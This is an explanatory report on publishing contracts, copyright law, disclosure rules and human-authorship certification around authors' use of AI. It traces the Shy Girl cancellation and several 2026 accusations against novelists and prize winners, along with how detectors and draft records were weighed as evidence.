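Publishers want authors to be open about AI, but most contracts seem not to have mentioned authors' use of it when Wildfire and Orbit bought *Shy Girl* in mid-2025. Publishers relied on the originality warranty, the clause in which an author promises that the work is their own. Standard publishing contracts always include one, according to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, published a month after the cancellation. However, Hannah Bowman, speaking for the AI committee of the American literary agents' association, told Arnold-Ratliff in the summer of 2025 that some contracts now made authors promise explicitly that they had not used AI.

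### What Hachette asked of its authors

Hachette Book Group, Hachette's American company, told authors in its *Author AI FAQ* (last updated March 20, 2025) that their work had to be "original to them, and not generated by AI technology". Authors who used AI in creating the text had to give their editor a summary of how they had used it by the time they submitted the work. They didn't have to mention using it to brainstorm characters or titles, to do research, or to correct text with ordinary tools such as Microsoft Word's grammar checker. The company said the disclosure requirement would be part of its new contracts, so some authors with older contracts may have known of it only from this guidance.

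Ballard may never have seen it, because she may have had no contract with the American company. Orbit bought its rights to *Shy Girl* from Wildfire, a Hachette UK imprint. Hachette UK's *Our Position on AI* is only a statement of principle opposing "machine creativity" that replaces the work of authors, illustrators and translators.

The American guidance bars employees from putting authors' work into public models that train on what users enter. It also lists ways Hachette might use AI itself. For example, AI could identify AI-generated submissions to help editors get through "a high volume of low-quality entries". A year before the cancellation, the company was thus considering machine-written manuscripts, but as a problem of poor submissions, whereas *Shy Girl* was a popular book that Wildfire chose to buy.

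### What "original" means

A chapter written by ChatGPT would usually count as "original" if the word means only that nobody copied the text from another book, but not if it means that the person named on the cover wrote it. The Authors Guild holds that "original" has the same meaning as in copyright law, "created by a human author". It also holds that an author who hides more than a minimal amount of AI text may give the publisher the right to end the whole agreement.

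That is a reasonable reading, but not the only one. Copyright lawyers traditionally call a work original if its author did not copy it and it shows a little creativity. Many novelists who warranted before chatbots existed that their work was original probably took this as a promise not to plagiarise. The Authors Guild later released a contract clause about AI text, which it said was partly meant to show authors what "original to the author" meant.

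Editing makes the word harder to apply. Human editors have always added sentences to novels, and nobody accuses the author of breaking a warranty when they do. If an LLM adds the same sentences, the author has written just as much of the book, but the Guild would still count those sentences against the author if there were more than a few.

The Guild also thinks an author may break the warranty by using a plot that came entirely from AI, or by adopting AI-generated characters wholesale, even if the author writes every word. This is less certain than the rule about text, since novelists have always taken plots from friends, newspapers and older works.

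### Copyright in AI text

Publishers also have a commercial reason for caution. They pay for the exclusive right to sell a text, but US copyright law does not protect wording that a machine produced without enough human authorship. A rival can reprint an unprotected chapter without paying.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) states that using AI to assist a person's creativity does not affect copyright protection, but purely AI-generated material gets none. Prompts alone don't give the user enough control over the result, at least with the tools generally available at the time. In a book that mixes human and AI writing, copyright covers the human part, and the Office decides case by case whether a person contributed enough. Writers can also ask AI for an outline as long as they are "referencing, but not incorporating, the output", as Barnes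 & Thornburg's *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected* quotes the report.

If Ballard's account is right, she would probably still own the copyright in much of *Shy Girl*. The Copyright Office says that authors keep the copyright in any of their own work that remains "perceptible" in the AI's output. That would cover any of her sentences that survived the edit, and perhaps scenes an LLM had reworded but not replaced. Nobody would own the copyright in phrases an LLM had added.

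The courts have so far dealt with pictures. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image with the Copyright Office and named his AI system as its author. An appeals court upheld the Office's refusal in 2025, and on March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That left the appeals court's decision in place, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the question itself. The case offers little guidance on novels, because Thaler presented the picture as the machine's own work, while a novelist who used a chatbot would claim to be the author.

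In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Jason Allen is seeking copyright in a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He gave it more than 600 prompts, and the picture won first place at the Colorado State Fair, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. Allen argues that he is the author, just as a photographer is when using a camera. The Copyright Office replies that copyright covers only the expressive elements a person made. The case was still pending in a Colorado federal court on May 28, 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* was published. A win for Allen would strengthen the copyright claim of a novelist who had directed a chatbot through hundreds of revisions.

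Authors who use AI assistance can still get copyright protection, according to Jane Friedman, who says some agents and publishers are wrong to claim otherwise. In *AI and Publishing*, she explains that authors can own what they wrote themselves, their creative changes to AI text, and the way they selected or arranged that text. But an author who registers a book has to exclude the AI-generated parts, and the Authors Guild warns that knowingly failing to disclose them can amount to fraud on the Copyright Office.

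British law offers broader protection, and since 1988 it has covered computer-generated works that have no human author. When Wildfire bought *Shy Girl*, it therefore had less reason than Orbit to worry that nobody might own the copyright in part of the text. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 18, 2026, proposed ending this protection for works made wholly by computer and keeping it for AI-assisted ones.

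### Newer clauses and guidance

Publishers have since worded their rules differently. A week after Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, Penguin Random House told Publishers Weekly that its contracts required "original" work and that it had trained editorial staff to "set parameters around A.I. use" in conversation with authors and illustrators. This lets editors adapt the rule to each book, but what an author may do can then depend on what one editor said in conversation, which is hard to prove later.

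Bloomsbury's *AI Policy for Authors and Illustrators* (December 2025) is more specific. Authors may not submit any AI-generated text, but they may use AI for research, brainstorming and help with editing. They must use a private AI system for the editing, and they may not put any of their work into a publicly accessible one.

Agents have also set terms. The agency that barred running manuscripts through an LLM was worried about publishers doing this, but if such a term also binds the author, the author can't ask a chatbot where the plot is weak.

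In April 2026 the Authors Guild added a clause on authors' use of AI to its model book contracts. Under the Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, the author must tell the publisher about any AI-generated text in the manuscript and may not include more than "[a de minimis/5%]" of it. The author and publisher choose between the two bracketed limits. *De minimis* is a legal term for an amount too small to matter, while 5 percent of an 80,000-word novel is 4,000 words, which could be a whole chapter. The clause also bars the publisher from making the author use AI or work from AI-generated text.

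The clause is clearer than the word "original", but it does not define AI-generated text. An author who had a chatbot rewrite a love scene might believe that the scene contained none. The clause also has no exception for authors who don't know that their work contains AI-generated text.

The Guild revised its broader advice to writers on May 12, according to thehuman2ai's *Authors Guild updates AI best practices for writers* (2026). The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors*, apparently the previous version, told writers to rewrite any AI-generated text in their own voice before adopting it. By April the Guild was advising them not to let AI write for them at all, because "the words should be your own". The May revision added a section on legal and professional risks and another that sorts uses of AI by how much concern they raise. It also covers background uses, such as research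 or using a chatbot as a sounding board. The Guild did not ban AI, and it acknowledges that many writers already use it.

### Amazon's rule and the law on labels

Self-published authors make no warranties to a publisher, so Amazon's disclosure rule matters more for them. It requires them to disclose AI-generated text but not AI editing.

Amazon's rule depends on who produced the text first, while the Guild's clause depends on whose wording ends up in the manuscript, so the two can lead to opposite results. An author who generates a chapter with an LLM and then replaces every sentence must disclose it to Amazon, but might have nothing to report under the Guild's clause. If the author writes the chapter and lets an LLM replace every sentence, Amazon doesn't require disclosure, even though the manuscript could be far over the Guild's limit.

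Amazon's rule also doesn't inform readers, because the company does not publish the answers. The Guild tried and failed to persuade it to publish them. Some authors whose e-books Chakrabarty and colleagues flagged may have told Amazon about the AI text, but their readers could not see those disclosures.

No general law in the US or the UK requires a label on an AI-written novel. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, wrote in March 2026 that Congress had not acted on the Guild's requests for such a requirement. The UK Government said the same month that Britain had no obligation to label AI-generated content, and proposed to work with industry on best practice. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A novel would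 ordinarily fall outside this rule.

### Four uses of AI under these rules

The table applies the rules to an American author. The entries on the warranty follow the Guild's reading, which a court might not share.

| Use of AI | Hachette Book Group guidance, 2025 | Originality warranty | US copyright | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author asks for plot ideas | No disclosure | Safe, unless the whole plot comes from AI | Unaffected if the author writes the text | No disclosure |
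| The author has AI polish a draft | No disclosure for ordinary grammar tools; a summary for anything more | Possible breach if more than a little AI wording stays in undisclosed | Covers the author's surviving work, probably not the AI's wording | No disclosure |
| A hired editor uses AI unseen | Disclosure expected, but the author has nothing to report | Possible breach, depending on the contract's wording | Same as for a polished draft | Probably no disclosure, unless the editor generated new passages |
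| The author generates chapters | Not acceptable | Breach, unless the publisher agreed | None for unaltered AI text | Disclosure |

The hardest case is the one Ballard describes, in which an editor uses AI without the author's knowledge. A warranty can include the words "to the best of the author's knowledge", which protect an author who was honestly mistaken. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* gives two examples of promises in a typical book deal, and applies those words to the accuracy of facts but not to originality. If Ballard's contract followed that pattern, Hachette could hold her to the promise of originality even if she did not know what the editor had done.

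For a draft that AI has edited from start to finish, the Authors Guild suggests a rule of thumb in the same document: the author should ask whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. This helps in extreme cases, since correcting punctuation doesn't make an editor a co-author, but it is less helpful for heavy line editing. The Guild also asks authors to ignore the well-known cases in which editors at publishing houses substantially rewrote books without taking credit.

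### Marks for human-written books

Few rules require authors to label AI text, so several organisations now let them label their books as written by people. The Authors Guild started a certification called Human Authored for its members in January 2025 and opened it to anyone published in the US in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside service. Every author signs a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text, apart from minor amounts such as grammar corrections, but the Guild does not check the manuscript. The book then gets a logo and a number that readers can look up in a public database.

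The Authors Guild at first said that brainstorming and outlining with AI did not disqualify a book from its Human Authored certification. Authors complained that a detailed enough outline could replace most of the creative work, and the Guild removed both words from its definition, according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The Guild still tells applicants that they may outline with AI if the use is "merely preparatory" and none of the AI's text appears in the book.

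In Britain, the Society of Authors launched its own Human Authored label at the London Book Fair in March 2026, in partnership with the Guild. Publishing Degree's *Dynamics of Power Authors Publishers and AI* (2026) says the novelist Tracy Chevalier announced it. Members register their books for free and can put the logo on the back cover. This scheme also seems to depend on the author's word. Edwards (2026), in *Proud to be a Human Author*, reports being unable to use the logo on books first published before 2020, though the American scheme has no such limit. Currier (2026) quotes a Guardian editorial in which the society called the label a "sticking plaster" in the absence of labels on AI content.

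Books by People, a British company, certifies publishers instead of individual books. It reviews a publisher's editorial practices and some sample titles before letting the publisher put a stamp on its covers. Co-founder Esme Dennys told Publishers Weekly (*Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps*, 2025) that the company had rejected AI detectors because they were too easy to fool and made too many mistakes. The first four publishers were small independents, including Galley Beggar Press. According to Rare Book Monthly, the company's standard is stricter than the Guild's and allows AI only for tasks like spelling and formatting. People read the sample titles before certifying a publisher, but a sample can miss a novel written by an LLM.

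Other schemes use software. Verify My Writing runs the text through Pangram and gives a seal to books that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. Authortegrity had not yet launched when Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* described it, but it planned to count a book as human-authored if people had created half of it. Some novelists print a statement on the copyright page that they used no AI. *Don't train your model on my novel*, a study of such notices, found them in a sizeable minority of recent books.

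#### Friedman's objections and the Guild's reply

In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman argues that a certificate means little if nobody verifies the claim. She worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who are not candid about AI, misunderstand the risks, or think their own use of it is acceptable. After talking to small presses that run Pangram on their contracted authors' work, she guessed that between a quarter and half of books, particularly nonfiction, contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She knows of no study showing that a human-authorship mark helps a book sell, and suspects that certification schemes take advantage of writers' anger and insecurity.

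Rasenberger replied that the Guild created the mark because members asked for it, and that the Guild would rather see labels on AI-generated books. She rejected the idea that self-certification is worthless, arguing that few people would risk the legal consequences of lying for an optional logo. An author who knowingly certifies AI text breaks a contract, infringes a trademark and probably commits consumer fraud, and could be liable for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Guild may add a detector once it finds one that is reliable enough.

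The threat of a lawsuit is real and probably deters casual cheats. But the Authors Guild would have to learn of a false claim and then prove it, while maintaining that no reliable test for AI text exists. It relies on its own monitoring and on reports from authors and readers, and those reports could include the same kind of accusations that Ballard faced. The Guild also defends the scheme by saying that publishers trust an author's warranty and don't run an AI detector before signing. That comparison became weaker once Penguin Random House acknowledged using AI detection.

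The mark wouldn't have prevented a case like the one Ballard describes. If she believed she had written every word, she could have signed the agreement honestly, and *Shy Girl* could have carried a certificate of human authorship. Friedman's copy editor, Nicole Klungle, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, said she would value a signal that a book was written entirely by humans, but only if it offered stronger proof than the mark does.

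### Whether penalties make authors hide AI use

McIlroy argues that penalties push authors to hide their use of AI. An author who admits to it may lose a deal at once, but would otherwise lose it only if somebody found out. The agent Vicky Weber's submission form is a small example of this incentive, since it lets writers who have been blocked change their answer about AI.

Fear is only part of the reason authors don't disclose their AI use, though. Some of the authors Friedman worries about think their use is acceptable, so they see nothing to disclose. Lighter penalties wouldn't change their minds about that, but a list of examples like Hachette's might. A publisher that never penalised anyone would also struggle to get authors to follow its disclosure rule.

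Publishers could reduce the problem by treating concealment more severely than use. The Authors Guild suggests a similar approach. It says publishers will approve AI text where it makes sense, such as in a novel with a character who uses AI, and tells authors to get the permission into the contract. This works for authors who plan ahead, but is less help to one who learns halfway through production that a freelance editor ran the book through a chatbot. Reporting it could end the contract, while an author who says nothing might avoid any penalty if no reader notices. A publisher that wants authors to report this would have to tell them beforehand what will happen to the book.

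## Later accusations against authors, May to November 2026

In the eight months after Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, at least four more authors faced public accusations of using AI. A foundation investigated one of them, Jamir Nazir, and then gave him its top prize. Jerry Falade, Thélyson Orélien and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost book deals, though nobody has released proof that AI wrote their novels.

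### Jamir Nazir and the Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize names five regional winners each year, then picks an overall winner from among them. On May 12 the magazine *Granta* published the 2026 regional winners, as it had done with each year's winners since 2012. The Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, follows a man who lusts after another woman and tries and fails to kill his wife.

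Readers alleged that a chatbot had written Jamir Nazir's prize-winning story. They pointed to features of its style and shared results from AI detectors, according to a Daily Star report in Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Ballard's accusers had cited the same kinds of evidence in January.

Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reports that Pangram processed all the winning stories since 2012 and marked those by Nazir and two other writers as made with at least "some" AI. The older winners are a useful control because nobody could have used ChatGPT before late 2022. With five winners a year, the test covered about 75 stories, and if Pangram regularly mistook Commonwealth literary prose for AI output, it would probably have flagged far more than three. This doesn't show that it was right about Nazir's story.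 Kejera, who considers detectors unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English, adds that the writers had not given permission for the test.

Amid the accusations, *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, reviewed the regional winners. Its director general, Razmi Farooq, said the reviewers had examined the writers' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that none of the winning stories involved AI. Nazir would have had to hand over these records, which were presumably his main answer to his accusers.

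Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported on June 30 that the foundation was satisfied and had made Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story original, "poetic and deeply moving".

The foundation's finding deserves some weight. The foundation saw documents that the accusers had not seen, and if it had doubts, it could have given the top prize to one of the other four writers without explaining why. But it had an interest in the outcome, because clearing Nazir also vindicated the judges who had picked him.

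A similar case involved a second prize in October, when *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara about "The Blue Fighter", the story that had just won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram had flagged almost all of the story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI, and the Caine Prize spent a month interviewing those involved and examining drafts and timestamps. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (December 5, 2026), the investigators established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and the award stood.

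*The Atlantic* defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human. This counts against the view that the software can't handle African writers' English, but the 27 hours count equally against the view that Kundizeza simply pasted in a finished story. NPR's account offers no explanation that fits both facts.

### Jerry Falade's crime novel

Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Fourteen publishers bid for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, in the summer of 2026. Minotaur Books, a Macmillan imprint, won the auction with a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million (SmarterArticles, *Guilty Until Proven Human*, 2026). On July 29, about two weeks after the novel was the most sought-after debut in American publishing, Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew it.

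Allegations of AI use were circulating by then. The agency told publishers in a letter that it could no longer support the project because it couldn't verify that its client had written the whole book. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, the agency also wrote that the affair raised "so many questions about authorship", which it called "questions for another day".

Marc Gerald, the agent who had championed the novel, said the agency had vetted it with Falade for AI use during submission but could no longer substantiate the answers. The agency also indicated that Falade's account had changed in some respects. SmarterArticles points out that this stated reason did not include a finding that AI had written the book.

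A changed account is serious, and an agent can notice one without software. But outsiders can't judge it without knowing what changed. An author who first said he used no AI might later remember asking a chatbot to check his spelling, or he might admit to generating whole chapters.

Europa Content also gave up a commission that would have been $360,000 at the usual 15 percent of $2.4 million, so it had a good reason to believe Falade if it could. But it has to sell other clients' books to the same publishers, and they would remember a novel they had to drop after paying for it.

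Falade said the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice all came from him. He said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development. According to *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, he denied the allegations and blamed them on racial bias.

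His list covers nearly everything in a novel except the wording, although "voice" comes close. An author who had written every sentence could truthfully say all of it, and perhaps so could one who had let an LLM polish a draft, though this may be reading too much into a paraphrase. An agency would still want to ask about the sentences specifically, because Minotaur might not have been able to copyright any that an LLM wrote.

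The deal collapsed without any published finding on how Falade wrote the book. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), a reprint from the Tunisian newspaper La Presse, described the novel as one of two withdrawn from sale, but it was still a manuscript.

### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian poet and novelist, was already having success with his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") when his accusers appeared. Les Éditions du Boréal in Quebec had discovered the book, and Grasset published it in France. It won the Prix du Roman Fnac, awarded by the French bookselling chain, and was one of sixteen novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, the most prestigious award in French literature.

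In September an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Denounce your Claude", after Anthropic's chatbot) accused the French novelist of writing *C'était ça ou mourir* almost entirely with AI. It posted a result from the detector Pangram that rated the text 100 percent AI-generated, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing tools to novelists, so it has a commercial interest in how people see such cases. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), the detector's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI-generated writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and carried some uncertainty.

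Orélien rejected the charge and said he had drafted the novel in 2019. He also called the accusations a racist plot, according to Chauvin (2026) in *Rentrée littéraire 2026*. A 2019 draft would predate ChatGPT by three years, though someone could have run the text through an LLM later.

Bock (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*, describes a media frenzy in which journalists retested Orélien's prose and found old plagiarism. Chauvin (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien*, reported that by September 25 Orélien faced serious plagiarism accusations in Quebec as well.

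#### The academy's decision

Philippe Claudel, the novelist who presides over the Académie Goncourt, at first urged caution, as quoted in franceinfo's *L’écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA*. But on September 25 the academy removed the novel from its list, according to RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026). Some later reports mistakenly put the removal in October.

The academy said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of an AI, a more definite statement than any Hachette made about *Shy Girl*. It added that it wanted to protect the integrity of the prize. A month later, in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), Claudel defended the decision, saying that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector one used, and citing the plagiarism.

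Agreement among detectors is some evidence of AI authorship, but it is limited because their errors can overlap. The plagiarism is weaker evidence. If Orélien copied passages in older texts, that hurts his credibility, but it doesn't suggest that an LLM wrote this novel. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, complains that the two charges became mixed up and accuses literary institutions of sacrificing an author to preserve their own authority. A prize jury can remove any book from its list, and documented plagiarism would have been a reasonable ground by itself, but the academy also chose to make a claim about AI.

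#### What his publishers did

In September, Boréal suspended promotion of Orélien's novel, while his publishers still disputed the accusation. Orélien had begun gathering evidence that he had written the book himself, but Boréal confirmed that he had given up by October 19, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026).

A few days later, Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) reports that an outside analysis had found traces of AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files (information such as which program created a file and when). Friedman describes the evidence as coming from early versions of the manuscript, which might have cleared Orélien but may have hurt him instead.

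Unlike a reader's suspicion or a detector's score, this evidence doesn't depend on how the prose reads. But a marker might remain in a file either because a chatbot wrote a chapter or because someone used an AI tool to correct or reformat it. Boréal said that it couldn't establish exactly how AI was used and that there might never be a definitive answer.

The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, due in spring 2027, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Rowohlt cited undisclosed use of generative AI, which it said undermines authorship. This complaint differs from the academy's and requires only that the author used an LLM without disclosing it, however much of the text the LLM wrote. Boréal's analysis supports this narrower charge much better than it supports the X account's claim that AI wrote nearly everything.

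### Kathryn O'Connor Mertens and *Wild Horse Country*

In November a publisher raised concerns about an unpublished novel, *Wild Horse Country*, the first by the Canadian-born writer Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. It is about an Englishwoman who goes to Nevada after her estranged father's death and falls in love at his sanctuary for wild horses. Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, was offering it in several countries. The German publisher Ullstein had bought two books in a pre-empt (an early offer meant to head off an auction), and offers had come from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). The entertainment journalist Jeff Sneider heard that the US rights were about to sell for "a ton" of money.

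O'Keefe had taken more precautions than most agents are known to take. In a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reprinted from Sneider's newsletter, she wrote that the agency's agreement with clients forbids using AI to create their work, except for background research. She had also run portions of the novel through Grammarly's and Winston AI's detectors, and both had rated them as human-written.

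Then a British publisher, reportedly Cornerstone, told O'Keefe that Pangram had indicated that the text contained AI-generated writing. Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She admitted using Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools but denied that an LLM had played any part in her prose. O'Keefe consulted the agency's two managing directors and dropped Mertens on the same day the publisher got in touch. The letter suspended every deal for the novel and promised to unwind those already agreed.

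The letter doesn't give a percentage, identify the passages Pangram marked, or include what Mertens said about them. The results from the detectors that passed the book are also inconclusive. O'Keefe had tested only portions, so Pangram may have flagged pages that the others never received.

O'Keefe wrote that she could not represent any work that was AI "generated or enhanced". Depending on how "enhanced" is read, this might cover some of Grammarly's corrections, whereas Hachette's American guidance lets authors use ordinary grammar checkers without disclosing it. A rule that broad leaves an author little room to explain a mixed result, though nothing in the letter suggests that O'Keefe dropped Mertens over grammar corrections.

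Niumata writes in *The $2.5 Million Question* that Pangram rated Schmidt's newsletter 80 percent AI, though Schmidt says she wrote every word. A single anecdote doesn't outweigh the larger tests in which Pangram rarely flagged human writing as AI, but it describes the kind of error that O'Keefe would have had to rule out before relying on one scan.

Mertens denied the allegations in a statement. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she says that drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself. According to Entangled Text, she is taking legal advice and has taken down her social media accounts. Friedman reports that many writers were outraged that a score had counted for more than her records, and that some agents were angry with O'Keefe for not defending her client. On December 1 the agent Kate McKean addressed whether agents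 were scanning writers' work in *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (2026), subtitled "We have so many better things to do."

### How the decisions compare with Hachette's

The people who acted in these cases were often answering different questions, which explains much of the difference in the results.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Stage | Who acted | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
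| *Shy Girl* | Readers, then Pangram and the New York Times | On sale in the UK, two months before US release | Hachette | A review of the text, with no findings published |
| Nazir | Readers | After magazine publication, before the overall prize | Commonwealth Foundation | Drafts and notes showed no AI use |
| Falade | Allegations circulating by July | After the auction, before publication | His agents | They could not verify that he wrote it all |
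| Orélien | An anonymous X account | On sale and on a prize list | Académie Goncourt, then two publishers | AI authorship "in all likelihood"; later, file metadata and non-disclosure |
| Mertens | A publisher | On submission, with some deals agreed | Her agent | One detector's result left a serious doubt |

The Commonwealth Foundation decided that the records showed human authorship. The Académie Goncourt decided that AI authorship was likely, applying a standard close to the ordinary one in civil court. Europa Content and O'Keefe asked only whether they could still vouch for the book, so a doubt that nobody could remove was enough to end the deal. That standard may penalize innocent authors as well as guilty ones. Wall made a similar point about *Shy Girl* in April, warning that a cancellation looks like confirmation of guilt even if it reflects only doubt.

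Agents have a practical reason to use the lower standard. They ask publishers to pay for a book and rely on the author's promise that it is original, whereas a prize foundation gives money for a story it already has. Withdrawing early also does little harm to anyone except the author. Hachette had printed and sold copies of *Shy Girl* by the time it acted, but O'Keefe could stop *Wild Horse Country* with a letter.

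Nazir and Mertens offered much the same kind of evidence, but one won a prize and the other lost her agent. People dispute whether drafts can prove authorship, but the time spent on them varied widely. The Commonwealth Foundation announced its conclusion seven weeks after *Granta* published the story, and the Caine Prize took a month. O'Keefe had less than a day. Hachette announced its decision a day after the Times got in touch, though it may have done some work before then. A longer inquiry doesn't necessarily help the author. Boréal's took about a month and found evidence against Orélien, which gave Boréal something more specific to act on than a percentage.

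Anyone with a copy of *Shy Girl* could count its similes or test the text again, as readers did with Nazir's story and journalists did with Orélien's novel. Falade's and Mertens's manuscripts were withdrawn early, so few people outside the trade have read them, and the public cannot tell whether the agents avoided a scandal or dropped a writer who had been honest.

#### Who gets tested

Race came up in nearly every case. Ballard's defenders raised it, and Falade and Orélien both said prejudice was behind the accusations. NPR notes that all the authors in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR, "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism."

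This could be true because the software misreads some writers' English, or because people are quicker to check some writers' work. For Pangram, the evidence for the first explanation is weak. NPR reports that most studies have found no false positives on non-native English writing, and the 25 earlier Caine winners passed as human. This evidence doesn't test the second explanation, because even an accurate detector exposes only the AI users whose work somebody checks. Testing it would require scanning the winners of many prizes, including those that mostly go to white authors, and publishing all the results.

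#### Where the comparison fails

Ballard says an acquaintance used AI on *Shy Girl*, so the dispute is mainly about how much the AI changed and who knew. Mertens and Kundizeza say no LLM wrote any of their prose. A false positive would be a complete defence for them but would explain very little in Ballard's case. Orélien's case also involves plagiarism, and Falade's depends on a conversation with his agents that outsiders haven't heard.

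These are also only the cases that became public, and not every public accusation ends in a withdrawal. H.M. Wolfe denied *The Atlantic*'s suggestion that a chatbot had partly written her bestseller *Daggermouth*, and readers on TikTok defended her, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026).

No court has examined any of this evidence. Friedman wrote in late November that nobody seemed to be suing publishers, agents or detection companies, many months after the first cases made headlines. Lawsuits are slow, and most writers can't afford them. An author who sued would also have to go through discovery, in which the other side could demand drafts, messages and any chatbot history.

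## Whether writers can prove that they wrote a book themselves

By the autumn of 2026, agents, publishers and prize organisers expected an author accused of using AI to show how they had written the book, although no rule required it. An author can't disprove a detector's score with the finished text alone, so disputes came to focus on drafts and notes. SmarterArticles writes that Falade's crime novel "failed to be provable" without failing any test, and that he had no tribunal to go to and no way to appeal.

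Falade complained that after the rumours began, "no one asked me anything" (quoted in Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, 2026). His agents said they had asked him about AI, so he may have meant that nobody asked to see his records.

Illingworth advises anyone who writes, including students and newsletter authors, to start an audit trail, and says the essential steps take twenty minutes. Timothy Trainer, an intellectual property lawyer and novelist, asks in *Novels, AI and "Evidence"* (2026) whether authors now have to save every day's edits and all their editor's notes. The agent Kate McKean thinks they don't need to do anything new, because their computers already keep time stamps and version histories.

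In September, Friedman (2026) wrote in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that the panic online bore little resemblance to what agencies and publishers were doing. But the fear had some basis, as two months later Mertens lost her agent despite showing eleven drafts and a notebook.

### What ordinary records show

A set of drafts shows the text at several moments but not what happened between them. If a chapter is much better in the fifth draft than in the fourth, the author may have worked hard on it or may have pasted it into a chatbot. A draft from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would be stronger evidence, and would come close to settling the matter if it already contained the disputed sentences. Orélien said he had a draft from 2019, but he gave up trying to prove his case. The date on a file is weak evidence, since anyone can change a computer's clock. A copy that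 an email provider or cloud service has held since the claimed date is much stronger.

Handwritten notes show planning, but a person can plan a novel and let an LLM write the sentences. Machines can also forge handwriting. Schneier's *Credible Handwriting Machine* describes a device meant to copy a particular student's handwriting, including its small irregularities. A novelist who wanted to cheat could more easily copy out a chatbot's notes by hand.

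Dated messages are harder to fake afterwards because the recipient has a copy. But people rarely send friends whole chapters, so messages are usually better evidence of where an idea came from than of who wrote the prose.

A document history shows more, because it records how the text was entered. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz drafts in Google Docs, which saves revisions automatically. Her post *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* quotes another novelist, Vera Kurian, on what such a history might reveal. Kurian types 50 to 60 words a minute with many typos, pauses to think, and goes back two paragraphs to fix "their". Pasted chatbot text appears all at once, but so does a scene that the author wrote in another file and pasted in. Someone checking the history can't tell the two apart unless the author also kept the other file.

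Bartz sees no good way for writers to prove that they wrote short pieces themselves. When a stranger called one of her online writing tips "infomercial slop", she could not show that she had written it herself.

### How the logging tools work

Several companies now sell software designed to keep such records. In November 2026 Wired reported on five products: Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, the makers say these products can record an author's typing and a document's revisions, and some add cryptographic hashes and timestamps to give the text a digital fingerprint.

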